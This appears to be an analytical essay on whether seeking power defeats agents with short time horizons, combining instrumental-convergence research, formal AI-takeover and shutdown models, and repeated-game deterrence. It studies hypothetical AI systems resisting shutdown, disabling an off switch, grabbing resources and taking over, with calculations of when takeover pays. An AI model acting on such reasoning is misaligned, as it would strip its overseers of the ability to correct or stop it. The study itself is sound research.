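# Is seeking power self-defeating for agents with narrow horizons?

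## What do power-seeking, a narrow horizon and self-defeat mean?

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against the wishes of others. Governments have it over citizens, employers over staff, and parents over small children. Since power helps with almost any aim, agents that want very different things may all have reason to seek it. This idea underlies one of the main worries about advanced artificial intelligence, that capable AI systems will try to take power from people whatever goals the systems have. A contrary view is that power-seeking tends to be self-defeating, because an agent that grabs power looks only a few steps ahead, relies on support that does not last, and loses what it won. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "a few steps ahead" and "self-defeating" mean, and each can mean several things.

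### Why power helps with most goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The agent wants everything else as a means to its final goals. Money, for example, helps both someone who hopes to travel and someone who hopes to found a school, even if neither cares about it for its own sake. The philosopher Parfit (1984) remarks in *Reasons and Persons* that being rich is an ultimate aim only for misers.

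The AI researcher Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to machines, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because then it could not play any more chess. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, including chess.

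Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of reaching one's goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, getting smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom hardly uses the word "power" in the argument, but Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most or all of these aims are ways of having more of it. Tarsney's formal analysis finds at least some truth in the thesis, but its predictions are limited because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent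 wants. The thesis is more predictive when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach.

An argument that nearly everyone would like to have power does not show that nearly everyone should seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will actually pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. The forum post *Alignment, conflict, powerseeking* adds that seeking power also produces conflict, and that avoiding harmful conflict is itself useful for most goals.

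Instrumental power-seeking is seeking power as a means to a final goal, and intrinsic power-seeking is seeking it for its own sake. Someone who runs for mayor to get a bridge built should lose interest in the office once the bridge stands, while someone who likes being mayor will want another term. Training might turn instrumental power-seeking into intrinsic power-seeking in AI systems. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and the agent finishes more reliably when it first secures spare computing capacity. The reward then strengthens the habit of securing capacity as well as the habit of finishing tasks, and the agent may go on hoarding capacity when no task requires it. This hypothesis matters for agents with narrow horizons because an agent that wants power for its own sake gets what it wants as soon as it takes over, so it doesn't need a long-term plan, whereas an agent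 that wants power as a means has to wait for the power to help it reach its goal.

### How far ahead an agent looks

Decision theorists and AI researchers usually describe an agent's patience with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the value of a payoff by δ for each step of delay. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one step later and 81 if it comes two steps later. A step can be a second or a year, depending on the problem.

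The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on all steps from now on, 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). An agent with δ = 0.9 puts as much total weight on the entire future as an agent without discounting would put on ten steps. Later payoffs still count, but less and less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a small chosen share of the total weight. The last column below sets that share at 1%.

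| δ | Effective horizon 1/(1−δ) | Weight on a payoff that many steps away | Steps that take in 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |

An agent with a very narrow horizon can be less tempted by a gain that leads to a later loss than an agent with a somewhat wider one. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) give a small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between two branches. The left one gives a reward of 10 at once. The right one gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its value to the agent is 50δ − 50δ², where δ is the discount factor and a lower δ means a narrower horizon. At δ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 12.5, so the agent prefers it. At δ = 0.9 it is worth only 4.5, because the agent counts the coming loss nearly in full. At δ = 0.1 it is also worth 4.5, because the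 agent barely values a gain that is one step away. Only agents with δ between about 0.28 and 0.72 choose the right branch. A seizure of power that needs some preparation and then provokes a revolt has the same structure, and it tempts agents whose horizon is long enough to include the gain but too short to give the revolt much weight.

A low δ can describe an agent with short concern or one with short foresight. An agent with short concern cares little or not at all about what happens after a near date. For example, a manager who will leave the company in a year might drive her staff hard to hit this year's figures, knowing that they will rebel the year after but not minding because she will be gone. An agent with short foresight fails to predict or plan for later consequences, whether or not it cares about them. A manager who means to stay for decades might drive his staff just as hard for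 the same figures, without seeing the rebellion coming. The two managers behave identically until the staff rebel.

Parfit's thought experiment shows that short concern and short foresight are separable in principle. He doubts the idea, which he traces back to Plato, that anyone who pictured the future vividly would care about it. In the experiment, a volunteer vividly imagines a pain and a pleasure without knowing when either would come. The volunteer then learns that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, or the reverse. Parfit thinks it likely that the volunteer's willingness to accept the package would depend on the order, although the imagining was equally vivid in both cases. Nobody ran the experiment, so his prediction is a considered guess.

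The machine-learning paper *POMRL* (2022) has a formal counterpart to the split. It uses one discount factor to measure how well a plan turned out and a second, lower one to set how far ahead the agent plans. An agent whose planning factor is lower than its evaluation factor has short foresight in the same sense as the second manager. When the agent has little data and a poor model of the world, a shorter planning horizon gives better results, because long plans built on a bad model go wrong. The best horizon lengthens as the agent gets more data.

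According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), discounting can also represent a hazard, which is a risk at each step that future payoffs never arrive. A ruler who sees a 10% chance each year of being killed or deposed will plan much as if δ were 0.9, however much he cares about the distant future. In such a case, insecurity causes the narrow horizon rather than the other way around.

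### What counts as defeat

A strategy is self-defeating when it serves the agent's own goals worse than an available alternative would have. People who call power-seeking self-defeating may mean any of three failures.

An agent may lose the power it took, as when a faction seizes the capital in autumn and is out by spring. This does not by itself show that seeking power was self-defeating. If the faction wanted power to free its imprisoned members and did so in the first week, it achieved its aim before losing power. But an agent that wants power for its own sake loses the thing it wanted.

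The agent may also keep its power while its goal fares worse. Imagine a king who wants a prosperous country and stays on the throne for forty years, but has to spend the treasury on guards and informers to do it. He succeeded if we count years in office, but he might have served his goal better with less power and a friendlier population. An intrinsic power-seeker cannot fail in this way, though it can still end up with less power than a gentler approach would have brought.

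In the remaining case, everyone who follows the strategy does worse because all of them follow it. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when, if everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Parfit's version, two suspects are questioned separately. Each gets ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve years. Confessing therefore saves each suspect two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had stayed silent. Parfit notes that many people describe the arms race between the United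 States and the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma, in which secret weapons research corresponds to confessing.

Parfit denies that this kind of collective failure shows that the self-interested strategy fails on its own terms, and his point also applies to power-seeking. Each suspect made the best choice available to a suspect acting alone. Both would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. So a world full of power-seekers may be wretched for all of them even though none of them has a better move. If the players meet again and each one's choice affects what the other does later, Parfit says it is no longer clear that defecting is better even for the defector.

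Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, restates Parfit's distinction between two kinds of individual self-defeat. It is direct when it comes from doing what a theory recommends, and indirect when it comes from trying to do it or being disposed to do it. Parfit sets aside cases of mere incompetence, such as a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps getting caught. A more interesting case is a motorist whose car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He offers a passing driver a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. But he never does what will be worse for him and cannot lie convincingly, so the driver can see that he would not pay. He spends the night in the desert because of his disposition, even though he made no mistake. An agent known to want power above everything may be in the same position when it looks for allies.

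The manager who leaves after a year has not failed by her own standards when the staff rebel in the second year, because she got what she wanted and did not care what happened after she left. The manager who stays has failed, because he cared about the later years and his own conduct ruined them. The agent with δ = 0.5 at the fork is like the manager who leaves. It ends with a net total of zero when it could have had 10, but it still did better by its own weighting, with 12.5 rather than 10.

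Parfit holds that on every plausible theory of self-interest, all parts of a person's life count equally, so someone who gives up a large later good for a small early one does what is worse for himself, whether he minds or not. This makes short concern bad for an agent's interests, but not necessarily self-defeating under the definition used here, which refers to goals. A subtler difficulty arises when the agent continues to exist and chooses repeatedly. Each time it seizes power, it creates problems for later, and at every later time it faces the problems left by all its earlier seizures. Parfit calls this an intertemporal dilemma and gives his own untidiness as an example: at each moment tidying up is not worth the effort, and as a result he achieves less at every moment. An agent with short concern can therefore do worse at each time by its own standards at that time, even though no single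 choice was a mistake by the standards it had when it chose.

### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that power-seeking defeats agents with narrow horizons runs as follows.

1. Power over others depends on how those others behave.
2. They respond to attempts to take power over them, by resisting or by withdrawing support.
3. The response comes after the gain.
4. An agent with a narrow horizon leaves the response out of account.
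5. So such an agent takes power that it cannot keep or use.

Most power that people have held plausibly depended on others. Henrekson (2021), in *In Defense of Good Power*, quotes the psychologist Dacher Keltner's "power paradox", in which having power erodes the skills that won it and the people on whom it rests come to feel threatened. But the degree of dependence varies. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI without serious rivals that gathers resources from uninhabited space with self-copying probes, which would not require anyone's cooperation.

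Resentment is only one source of the response. In a fable from the essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, neighbouring peoples freely join a wise king's realm, which becomes worth stealing as a result. The realm gets better at fending off outsiders but not at guarding against insiders, and eventually a rival noble poisons the king and takes everything. Coercion presumably makes matters worse, if *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* is right that unity imposed from above is less robust than willing cooperation.

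Whether seeking power is self-defeating depends a lot on when others respond. If they can make the attempt itself damaging to the agent, the damage falls within even a narrow horizon, and the agent may never try. If the agent gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no combination of others can reverse it, their response comes too late to matter, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

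Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that seeking power is self-defeating. To show that, one must also establish that the agent's own goals extend to the later loss and that some available alternative would have served those goals better. The first condition is false of an agent with short concern. The second can also be false, since an officer who expects to die in the next purge may seize power, hold it for only a month, and still have taken his best option.

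## When does an agent with a short horizon gain from seeking power?

For now, this section assumes that nobody adapts to what the agent does. Other people may still be a danger to it, but a constant one. This assumption sets aside the resistance and loss of support that would make seeking power self-defeating, and leaves the simpler question of whether power is worth seeking for an agent that puts little weight on the future. Often it is not, because seeking power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. But the answer depends on how late the benefit comes, how dangerous the agent's present position is, and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

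### Options nearby and options further off

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea that power helps with most goals a mathematical form. Their agent moves between states, each of which pays a fixed reward whenever the agent is in it, and it picks the plan with the highest discounted total. A state gives the agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions, that is, many different assignments of rewards to states. In symbols,

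Power(s, δ) = (1−δ)/δ × average of [V(s, δ) − R(s)],

where V(s, δ) is the value of the best plan starting from state s, R(s) is the reward at s itself, and the average runs over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes credit for where the agent already is, and the factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as δ approaches 1.

In their main example an agent can go to three places, and the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

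- In the shut-down state it stays forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number.
- The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can settle in whichever pays more. Its power there is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.
- The left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent can settle only in the one where it starts. If it visits the other, it has to come straight back. Its power there is (2/3 + δ/2)/(1+δ).

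At δ = 0, the left-hand and right-hand rooms give the agent the same power, 0.67. As δ approaches 1, the power in the left-hand room falls toward 0.58. An agent that cares only about the next step has two places to go in either room, and it loses nothing if it can't stay in one of those places.

According to the theorem about keeping options open, if one branch of a fork offers everything the other does, after a relabelling of the states, plus something more, then taking the wider branch is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, the wider branch is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the narrower one. This holds for every δ from 0 to 1, but at δ = 0 the two counts can be equal. An agent at δ = 0 moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward, and if rewards are random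 and independent, a state that leads nowhere is as likely to have the highest reward as one that leads to a hundred others.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, also shows how fast distant power loses its value. If an agent must first walk down a corridor of ℓ steps with no choices on the way, its power at the start is a weighted average of the power at the far end, with weight δ^ℓ, and the average reward, with weight 1 − δ^ℓ. For example, suppose the average reward is 0.5 and a ten-step corridor leads to a hall with a power of 0.9, where the agent can settle in the best of nine rooms. Power at the start of the corridor is then 0.86 for an agent with δ = 0.99, 0.64 for one with δ = 0.9, and barely more than 0.5 for one with δ = 0.5. A door that opens directly onto two rooms has a power of 0.67. Agents with δ above about 0.92 therefore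 have more power at the start of the corridor, while agents with a lower δ have more at the door, so seeking power would lead them to different places.

Experiments with simulated agents in grid mazes show the same pattern on a larger scale. At a low δ, an agent had roughly equal power at every junction, less in the corridors and least in the dead ends. One junction was at least ten steps from the far corner and a more central one was within seven steps of every cell, but the short-sighted agent had almost the same power at both. As the experimenters raised δ towards 0.99, power became concentrated in a few cells near the centre. This suggests that far-sighted agents sharing a world would want the same few positions, while short-sighted ones could more often make do with whatever was close by. However, the mazes held only one agent at a time, so the experiments don't show actual competition.

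The best-known consequence of the theory, that agents tend to avoid being shut down, depends even more on patience. Turner and colleagues prove it for δ = 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that dies ends up in a single "game over" state, while one that stays alive could end up in any of thousands of states, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions. Power changes smoothly with δ, so an action that gives strictly more power at δ = 1 also does so when δ is close enough to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to show that such actions also tend to be optimal there, and they only conjecture that agents with δ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

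*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the tendency to seek power beyond perfect planners to many other kinds of decision-makers, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Bad planning therefore doesn't by itself exempt short-sighted agents. They are exempt only if the benefits of power come too late to affect their decisions.

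### Time to take power and time to use it

An agent that wants power only as a means gains from seeking it only if it can both take the power and use it within its horizon. Suppose an assistant's only goal is to bring someone coffee within five minutes. If taking over the world would take longer than that, the assistant has no reason to try. If it would take four minutes, the takeover would help only if the assistant could use its new power to deliver the coffee in the remaining minute.

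How long a horizon must be for an agent to gain from seeking power depends on the agent's abilities as well as its goals. A week is short for a general planning a coup but might be long for a machine that can copy itself in seconds. The work people want from AI systems also affects how long their horizons need to be. A system asked to make money over the next year needs to care about outcomes up to a year away, which may or may not be long enough for it to gain from a takeover. It does not need to care about the next million years, so arguments for AI risk that assume an unlimited horizon need some further reason for that assumption.

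### Taking over or waiting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the trade-off. An AI system earns one unit of reward for every step it runs. At each step there is a probability p that people shut it down, after which it earns nothing. It can instead take over, which always works and ends the danger for good, but costs it C units and the ordinary reward for that step. The two choices are worth

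- waiting: 1 + δ(1−p) + δ²(1−p)² + … = 1/(1−δ(1−p))
- taking over: −C + δ + δ² + … = δ/(1−δ) − C

Saklakov also argues that people who expected a takeover would strike first, but these formulas keep p the same whatever the system does. The results for the paper's six cases are as follows.

| δ | p | C | Value of waiting | Value of taking over | Gain from taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 50.25 | 98 | +47.75 |
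| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | 50.25 | 49 | −1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 5.26 | 6 | +0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.26 | 4 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 | −0.33 |

The agent in the bottom row faces a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. It could remove that risk by giving up only one step's reward, but doing so would reduce its total expected reward by a quarter, which is a third of a step's reward. It therefore does better to keep working, although Saklakov describes it as roughly indifferent.

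When C = 0, setting the two values equal gives the equation (1−p)δ² − 2δ + 1 = 0, and its solution below 1 is the threshold

δ* = (1−√p)/(1−p).

Agents above the threshold gain from taking over and agents below it lose. The threshold is about 0.91 for p = 0.01, 0.76 for p = 0.1 and 0.59 for p = 0.5. The formula simplifies to 1/(1+√p), so the threshold never drops below one half, however dangerous the agent's position. This is equivalent to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. With p = 0.01, that is 11 steps, although shutdown would come after 100 steps on average. An agent's horizon can therefore be far shorter than its life expectancy and still be long enough to make a takeover worthwhile if it requires little sacrifice.

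The threshold is higher if the agent must give up reward to take over. The agent would give up at most 48.75 steps' worth of reward when δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and at most 3.74 when δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1.

These results undercut one of Saklakov's own main claims, that almost any misaligned agent will eventually want to take over. "Misaligned" here means only that the agent's reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people, and the claim allows exceptions only for perverse reward functions that favour being shut down. But the agent with δ = 0.5 has an ordinary reward function and never takes over. Saklakov bases the claim on the shutdown theorem, which Turner and colleagues prove for δ = 1. Even at δ = 1, the theorem doesn't imply that the exceptions are very rare. In the two-room example, if all the rewards are independent and uniformly random, a perfectly patient agent does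 best in the shut-down state about 24% of the time.

In the model, two agents can look equally impatient but differ in how much they gain from taking over. While an agent waits, a chance p of shutdown at each step works like extra discounting, so each step counts for δ(1−p) times as much as the one before. Taking over removes the danger, and the agent then discounts by δ alone. Suppose one agent has δ = 0.891 and faces no threat, while another has δ = 0.99 and faces a 10% chance of shutdown at each step. Both weigh the next step at 0.891 while they wait, and waiting is worth 9.17 to each. Taking over is worth 8.17 to the first agent, so it stays put, but 99 to the second. Someone who seems to live for the moment because he expects to be killed may therefore have a much stronger reason to seek power than someone who simply doesn't care about next year.

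So far δ has stood for how much the agent cares about the future, but an agent with short foresight plans as if δ were lower than it is. As long as nobody reacts, such an agent can err by seeking too little power, which is the opposite of the mistake that critics of power-seeking have in mind. Suppose it cares about the future with δ = 0.99 but plans as if δ were 0.9, and that p = 0.01 and C = 0. Its planning factor is just below the threshold for taking over, so it waits and gets 50.25 by its own standards, when taking over would have brought 99.

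A slower takeover requires more patience. If the agent had to go ten steps without reward to take over, instead of one, and nobody could shut it down in the meantime, the threshold for p = 0.01 would rise from 0.91 to about 0.97. The effective horizon needed would rise from 11 steps to about 35.

### When the attempt may fail

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes taking power look better than it is for any agent that people could defeat. To relax the assumption, suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability q, that the agent gets nothing at all if it fails, and that C is still 0. Taking over is then worth qδ/(1−δ), and it beats waiting only if

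q > (1−δ)/(δ(1−δ(1−p))).

| δ | p | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | none is enough |

At p = 0.1, an agent with δ = 0.9 would attempt a takeover at only slightly better than even odds, one with δ = 0.8 would need to be nearly sure of success, and one with δ = 0.7 would decline even if success were certain. An extremely patient agent has reason to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. With δ = 0.999 and p = 0.01, a one-in-ten chance is enough, because success would secure a thousand steps' worth of reward, while waiting yields only about 91. An agent therefore doesn't need a short horizon to make a reckless bid for power. In this model, agents are more willing to make one when they care a great deal about the distant future and don't expect to be around for it.

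These figures depend on what happens when an attempt fails. If the agent lost only some resources and kept running, it would need a smaller chance of success to justify trying. If it considered the consequences of failure worse than shutdown, it would need a larger one. The model also holds q constant. An agent whose chances were improving could have good reason to wait, and greater patience would then lead it to make its attempt later rather than earlier.

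### How far the theory predicts behaviour

In the models above, it is easy to tell which choice brings more power, because an agent either escapes the danger of shutdown or does not. But real choices tend to open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose, if we assume only that their goals do not favour any outcome in advance and that they are not indifferent to everything.

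The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The power to veto lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The power to promote lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, and values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, can expect 1 from the veto and 11/12 from promotion. An agent that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0, can expect 1/9 from the veto and 3/12 from promotion. So we can't tell which power agents will usually choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

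If a new position widens an agent's choices in every direction, every agent that is not indifferent among all outcomes will prefer it, and will even run some small risk of disaster to get it. More money or computing power might come close to this. But Tarsney's agents rank final outcomes and do not discount, so an agent with a short horizon must be modeled as indifferent between outcomes that differ only after a near date. A position that widens its control over only later events formally increases its power, but the agent would give up nothing to get it.

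One of Thorstad's objections to predicting behaviour from the theorems of Turner and colleagues concerns how they count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at any δ. Developers could then make AI systems safe just by offering them enough harmless states. If one replies that a sensible agent would value such similar states similarly, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence that they will avoid it.

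Another objection concerns the shuffling of rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a mathematically valid reward function, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have ended up with it. Similarly, AI systems get their goals from training, not from a random shuffle. This seems right, and it applies to horizons too. Training affects how far ahead a system looks, so the share of all possible reward functions that favour power is a poor guide to how many actual systems will seek it. The objection shows only that the theorems do not settle whether training will produce safe goals.

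Even a system that resisted shutdown would not necessarily try to disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for this further step, and cites the philosopher Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument from self-preservation needs substantial extra assumptions to support a prediction of catastrophe, including that the agent faces situations in which its acts would lead to one. For an agent with a short horizon, the argument would also have to assume that a catastrophic seizure of power could benefit the agent within that horizon.

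### Cheap power that pays at once

In Saklakov's model, short-sighted agents refrain from taking over only because the step spent on it earns no reward. If an agent could take over and still do its ordinary work in the same step, taking over would be worth 1/(1−δ), which is more than the value of not taking over, 1/(1−δ(1−p)), for every δ above zero. The agent with δ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 would then gain two thirds of a step's reward by taking over, instead of losing one third. If the takeover also brought an immediate bonus, even an agent with δ = 0 would take over.

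Many ways of gaining power take little time or effort. A program that needs ten minutes to finish a job, and can disable its off switch with one command, may have reason to do so even if it cares about nothing after the ten minutes are up. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that if a goal requires the agent to keep running for any length of time, a shutdown before that time is over makes the goal less likely to be achieved. Such an agent may also have reason to grab money, files or computing capacity that it can use immediately.

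An agent with a short horizon can also gain from seeking power if it is rewarded for the steps that lead there. According to a further result by Turner and colleagues, an agent's reward function can be changed so that at a low δ it follows the plan that was optimal for a more patient agent. Roughly, the new function rewards the agent at each step for the prospects it has gained. A firm does something similar when it pays a yearly bonus for market share. A manager who will leave next year then has reason to build up a dominant position that only her successors will use. A low δ therefore doesn't guarantee that such an agent is harmless.

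The incentive to seek power may still be weak. If an agent with δ = 0.1 and p = 0.01 could take over without losing any reward in the process, it would gain about a thousandth of one step's reward, so almost any immediate loss of reward would deter it.

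## Does the threat of retaliation make seizing power unprofitable?

So far, we have assumed that the people around the agent behave the same way whatever it does. In reality, victims often retaliate, and the agent may lose more than it gained. Whether it does depends largely on how soon they retaliate and how much the agent cares about what happens after it seizes power.

### How much patience deterrence takes

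The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, now played over and over by the same two players. Defecting here stands for grabbing something at the other's expense. The usual payoffs are

- T = 5 for a player who defects while the other cooperates,
- R = 3 for each if both cooperate,
- P = 1 for each if both defect,
- S = 0 for a player who cooperates while the other defects.

Suppose the victim cooperates until the first grab and then defects forever. An agent that never grabs gets 3 in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ). An agent that grabs gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). The threat deters the agent if cooperating is worth at least as much, and that condition simplifies to

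δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

This corresponds to an effective horizon of only two rounds. Over 100 rounds without discounting, the grabber collects 5 + 99 = 104 and the cooperator collects 300.

An agent with δ = 0.3 values grabbing at 5.43 and cooperating at 4.29. Grabbing is therefore the right choice by its own discounting, even though its prospects at every later moment will be worth 1.43 instead of 4.29. An agent with δ = 0.9 values cooperating at 30 and grabbing at 14. But if it fails to foresee retaliation, it expects to collect 5 in every round, which would be worth 50, so it grabs and gets only 14. Its grab is self-defeating because cooperating would have been worth more than twice as much to it. Short foresight could make an agent seek too little power when nobody reacted, but it can also make an agent seek too much when victims retaliate.

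Tit for tat is a less extreme rule than permanent retaliation. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, an agent can grab once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and return to normal. The agent gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so the threat deters it only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.67. Over 100 rounds, an agent that does this once collects 299 points, one less than if it had never grabbed. Forgiving victims therefore deter fewer agents than permanent retaliators do, and agents that grab anyway lose much less.

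### How fast the reply comes

If the grab goes unanswered for d rounds, the agent collects 5 in each of them before permanent retaliation begins. The condition for deterrence becomes δ^d ≥ 0.5, or

δ ≥ 0.5^(1/d).

| Rounds before retaliation (d) | δ needed for deterrence | Effective horizon | Grabber's total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 104 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 8 | 120 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 | 140 |
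| 50 | 0.99 | 73 | 300 |

Slow detection makes grabbing power profitable for quite patient agents as well. With a delay of five rounds, an agent with δ = 0.8 gains by grabbing. But the delay hardly raises the grabber's undiscounted total, which matches the cooperator's only if the grab goes unanswered for half of the 100 rounds.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same formula for two firms that keep their prices high by an unspoken understanding. Either firm can undercut the other and take the whole market until the other can change its price. In one of the paper's examples, the US government bought vaccines in bulk, which made auctions larger and rarer. A supplier then had more to gain from undercutting its rivals, and they had to wait longer to retaliate.

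The formula also implies that, to deter a very impatient agent, retaliation has to arrive before the agent's weight on the future drops to one half. If a round lasts a week and payoffs accrue evenly over time, an agent with δ = 0.3 reaches that point after about four days. Victims would therefore deter it by retaliating within a day, but not by retaliating after a week.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how response speed affects cooperation by having pairs of students play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. When players could see and answer each other's moves almost instantly, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89%. It was 25% when they could respond only at the end of each of eight equal intervals, and zero when they chose just once. In the instant version, players typically answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting gained almost nothing. They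 also forgave quickly. After a defection with more than ten seconds left, the defector was the first to resume cooperating in 82% of cases, and the other player was first in another 16%.

### What patience permits

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium at any δ for both players to always defect, because neither gains by cooperating with someone who never cooperates. When players are patient enough, there are other equilibria too, but this one remains.

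The general result is the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than some equilibrium of the single game would. They do so by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good if anyone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a lower minimum can suffice, since each player need only get more than the worst payoff the others could hold that player to. Their result covers all two-player games, and games with more players if the players can reward whoever carries out a punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma both minimums are 1, because anyone can secure that much by always defecting.

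Some of the possible outcomes are exploitative. Suppose one player grabs in every second round, the other always cooperates, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5, which the second accepts because open conflict would bring only 1. This arrangement is an equilibrium if both players have a δ of at least about 0.84. If the second player's δ is lower, they would rather grab 5 in a peaceful round and accept open conflict afterwards. The victim's patience therefore sustains the exploitation. Extortion strategies, which guarantee their user a larger share of any gain than the other player gets, are designed to produce outcomes of this kind.

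The threat of retaliation can also keep partners cooperating when they are taking from somebody else. The firms that Ivaldi and colleagues describe cooperate by overcharging their customers, and each keeps its prices high because it fears a price war. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient agents can leave others alone if each expects the others to do the same and to punish anyone who does not, but it gives no general reason to expect that they will.

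### When the end is known

If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, neither can threaten to retaliate afterwards, so both defect in that round. Nothing either does in the round before can then affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, however long the game. Even an agent that values future payoffs as much as present ones (δ = 1) has no reason to hold back if it knows when its dealings with the others will stop.

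People don't carry this reasoning all the way back to the first round. In the ten-round experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, most players cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth. In their own game, players could respond instantly and see how much time was left, yet the rate of mutual cooperation fell below 50% only when one second remained.

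When replies are fast, a player loses little by cooperating too long. In the version with the mildest temptation, if replies took 0.6 seconds, a player who cooperated to the end could lose at most about 1% of the full cooperative payoff compared with defecting at the best time. With eight intervals, the maximum loss was 10%. Fudenberg and Maskin offer another explanation, that even a small chance of facing an opponent who would retaliate "irrationally" near the end can sustain cooperation for most of a long game. Still, in Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, players cooperated significantly more in games with a random ending than in games of the same expected length with a fixed one.

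### Axelrod's tournaments

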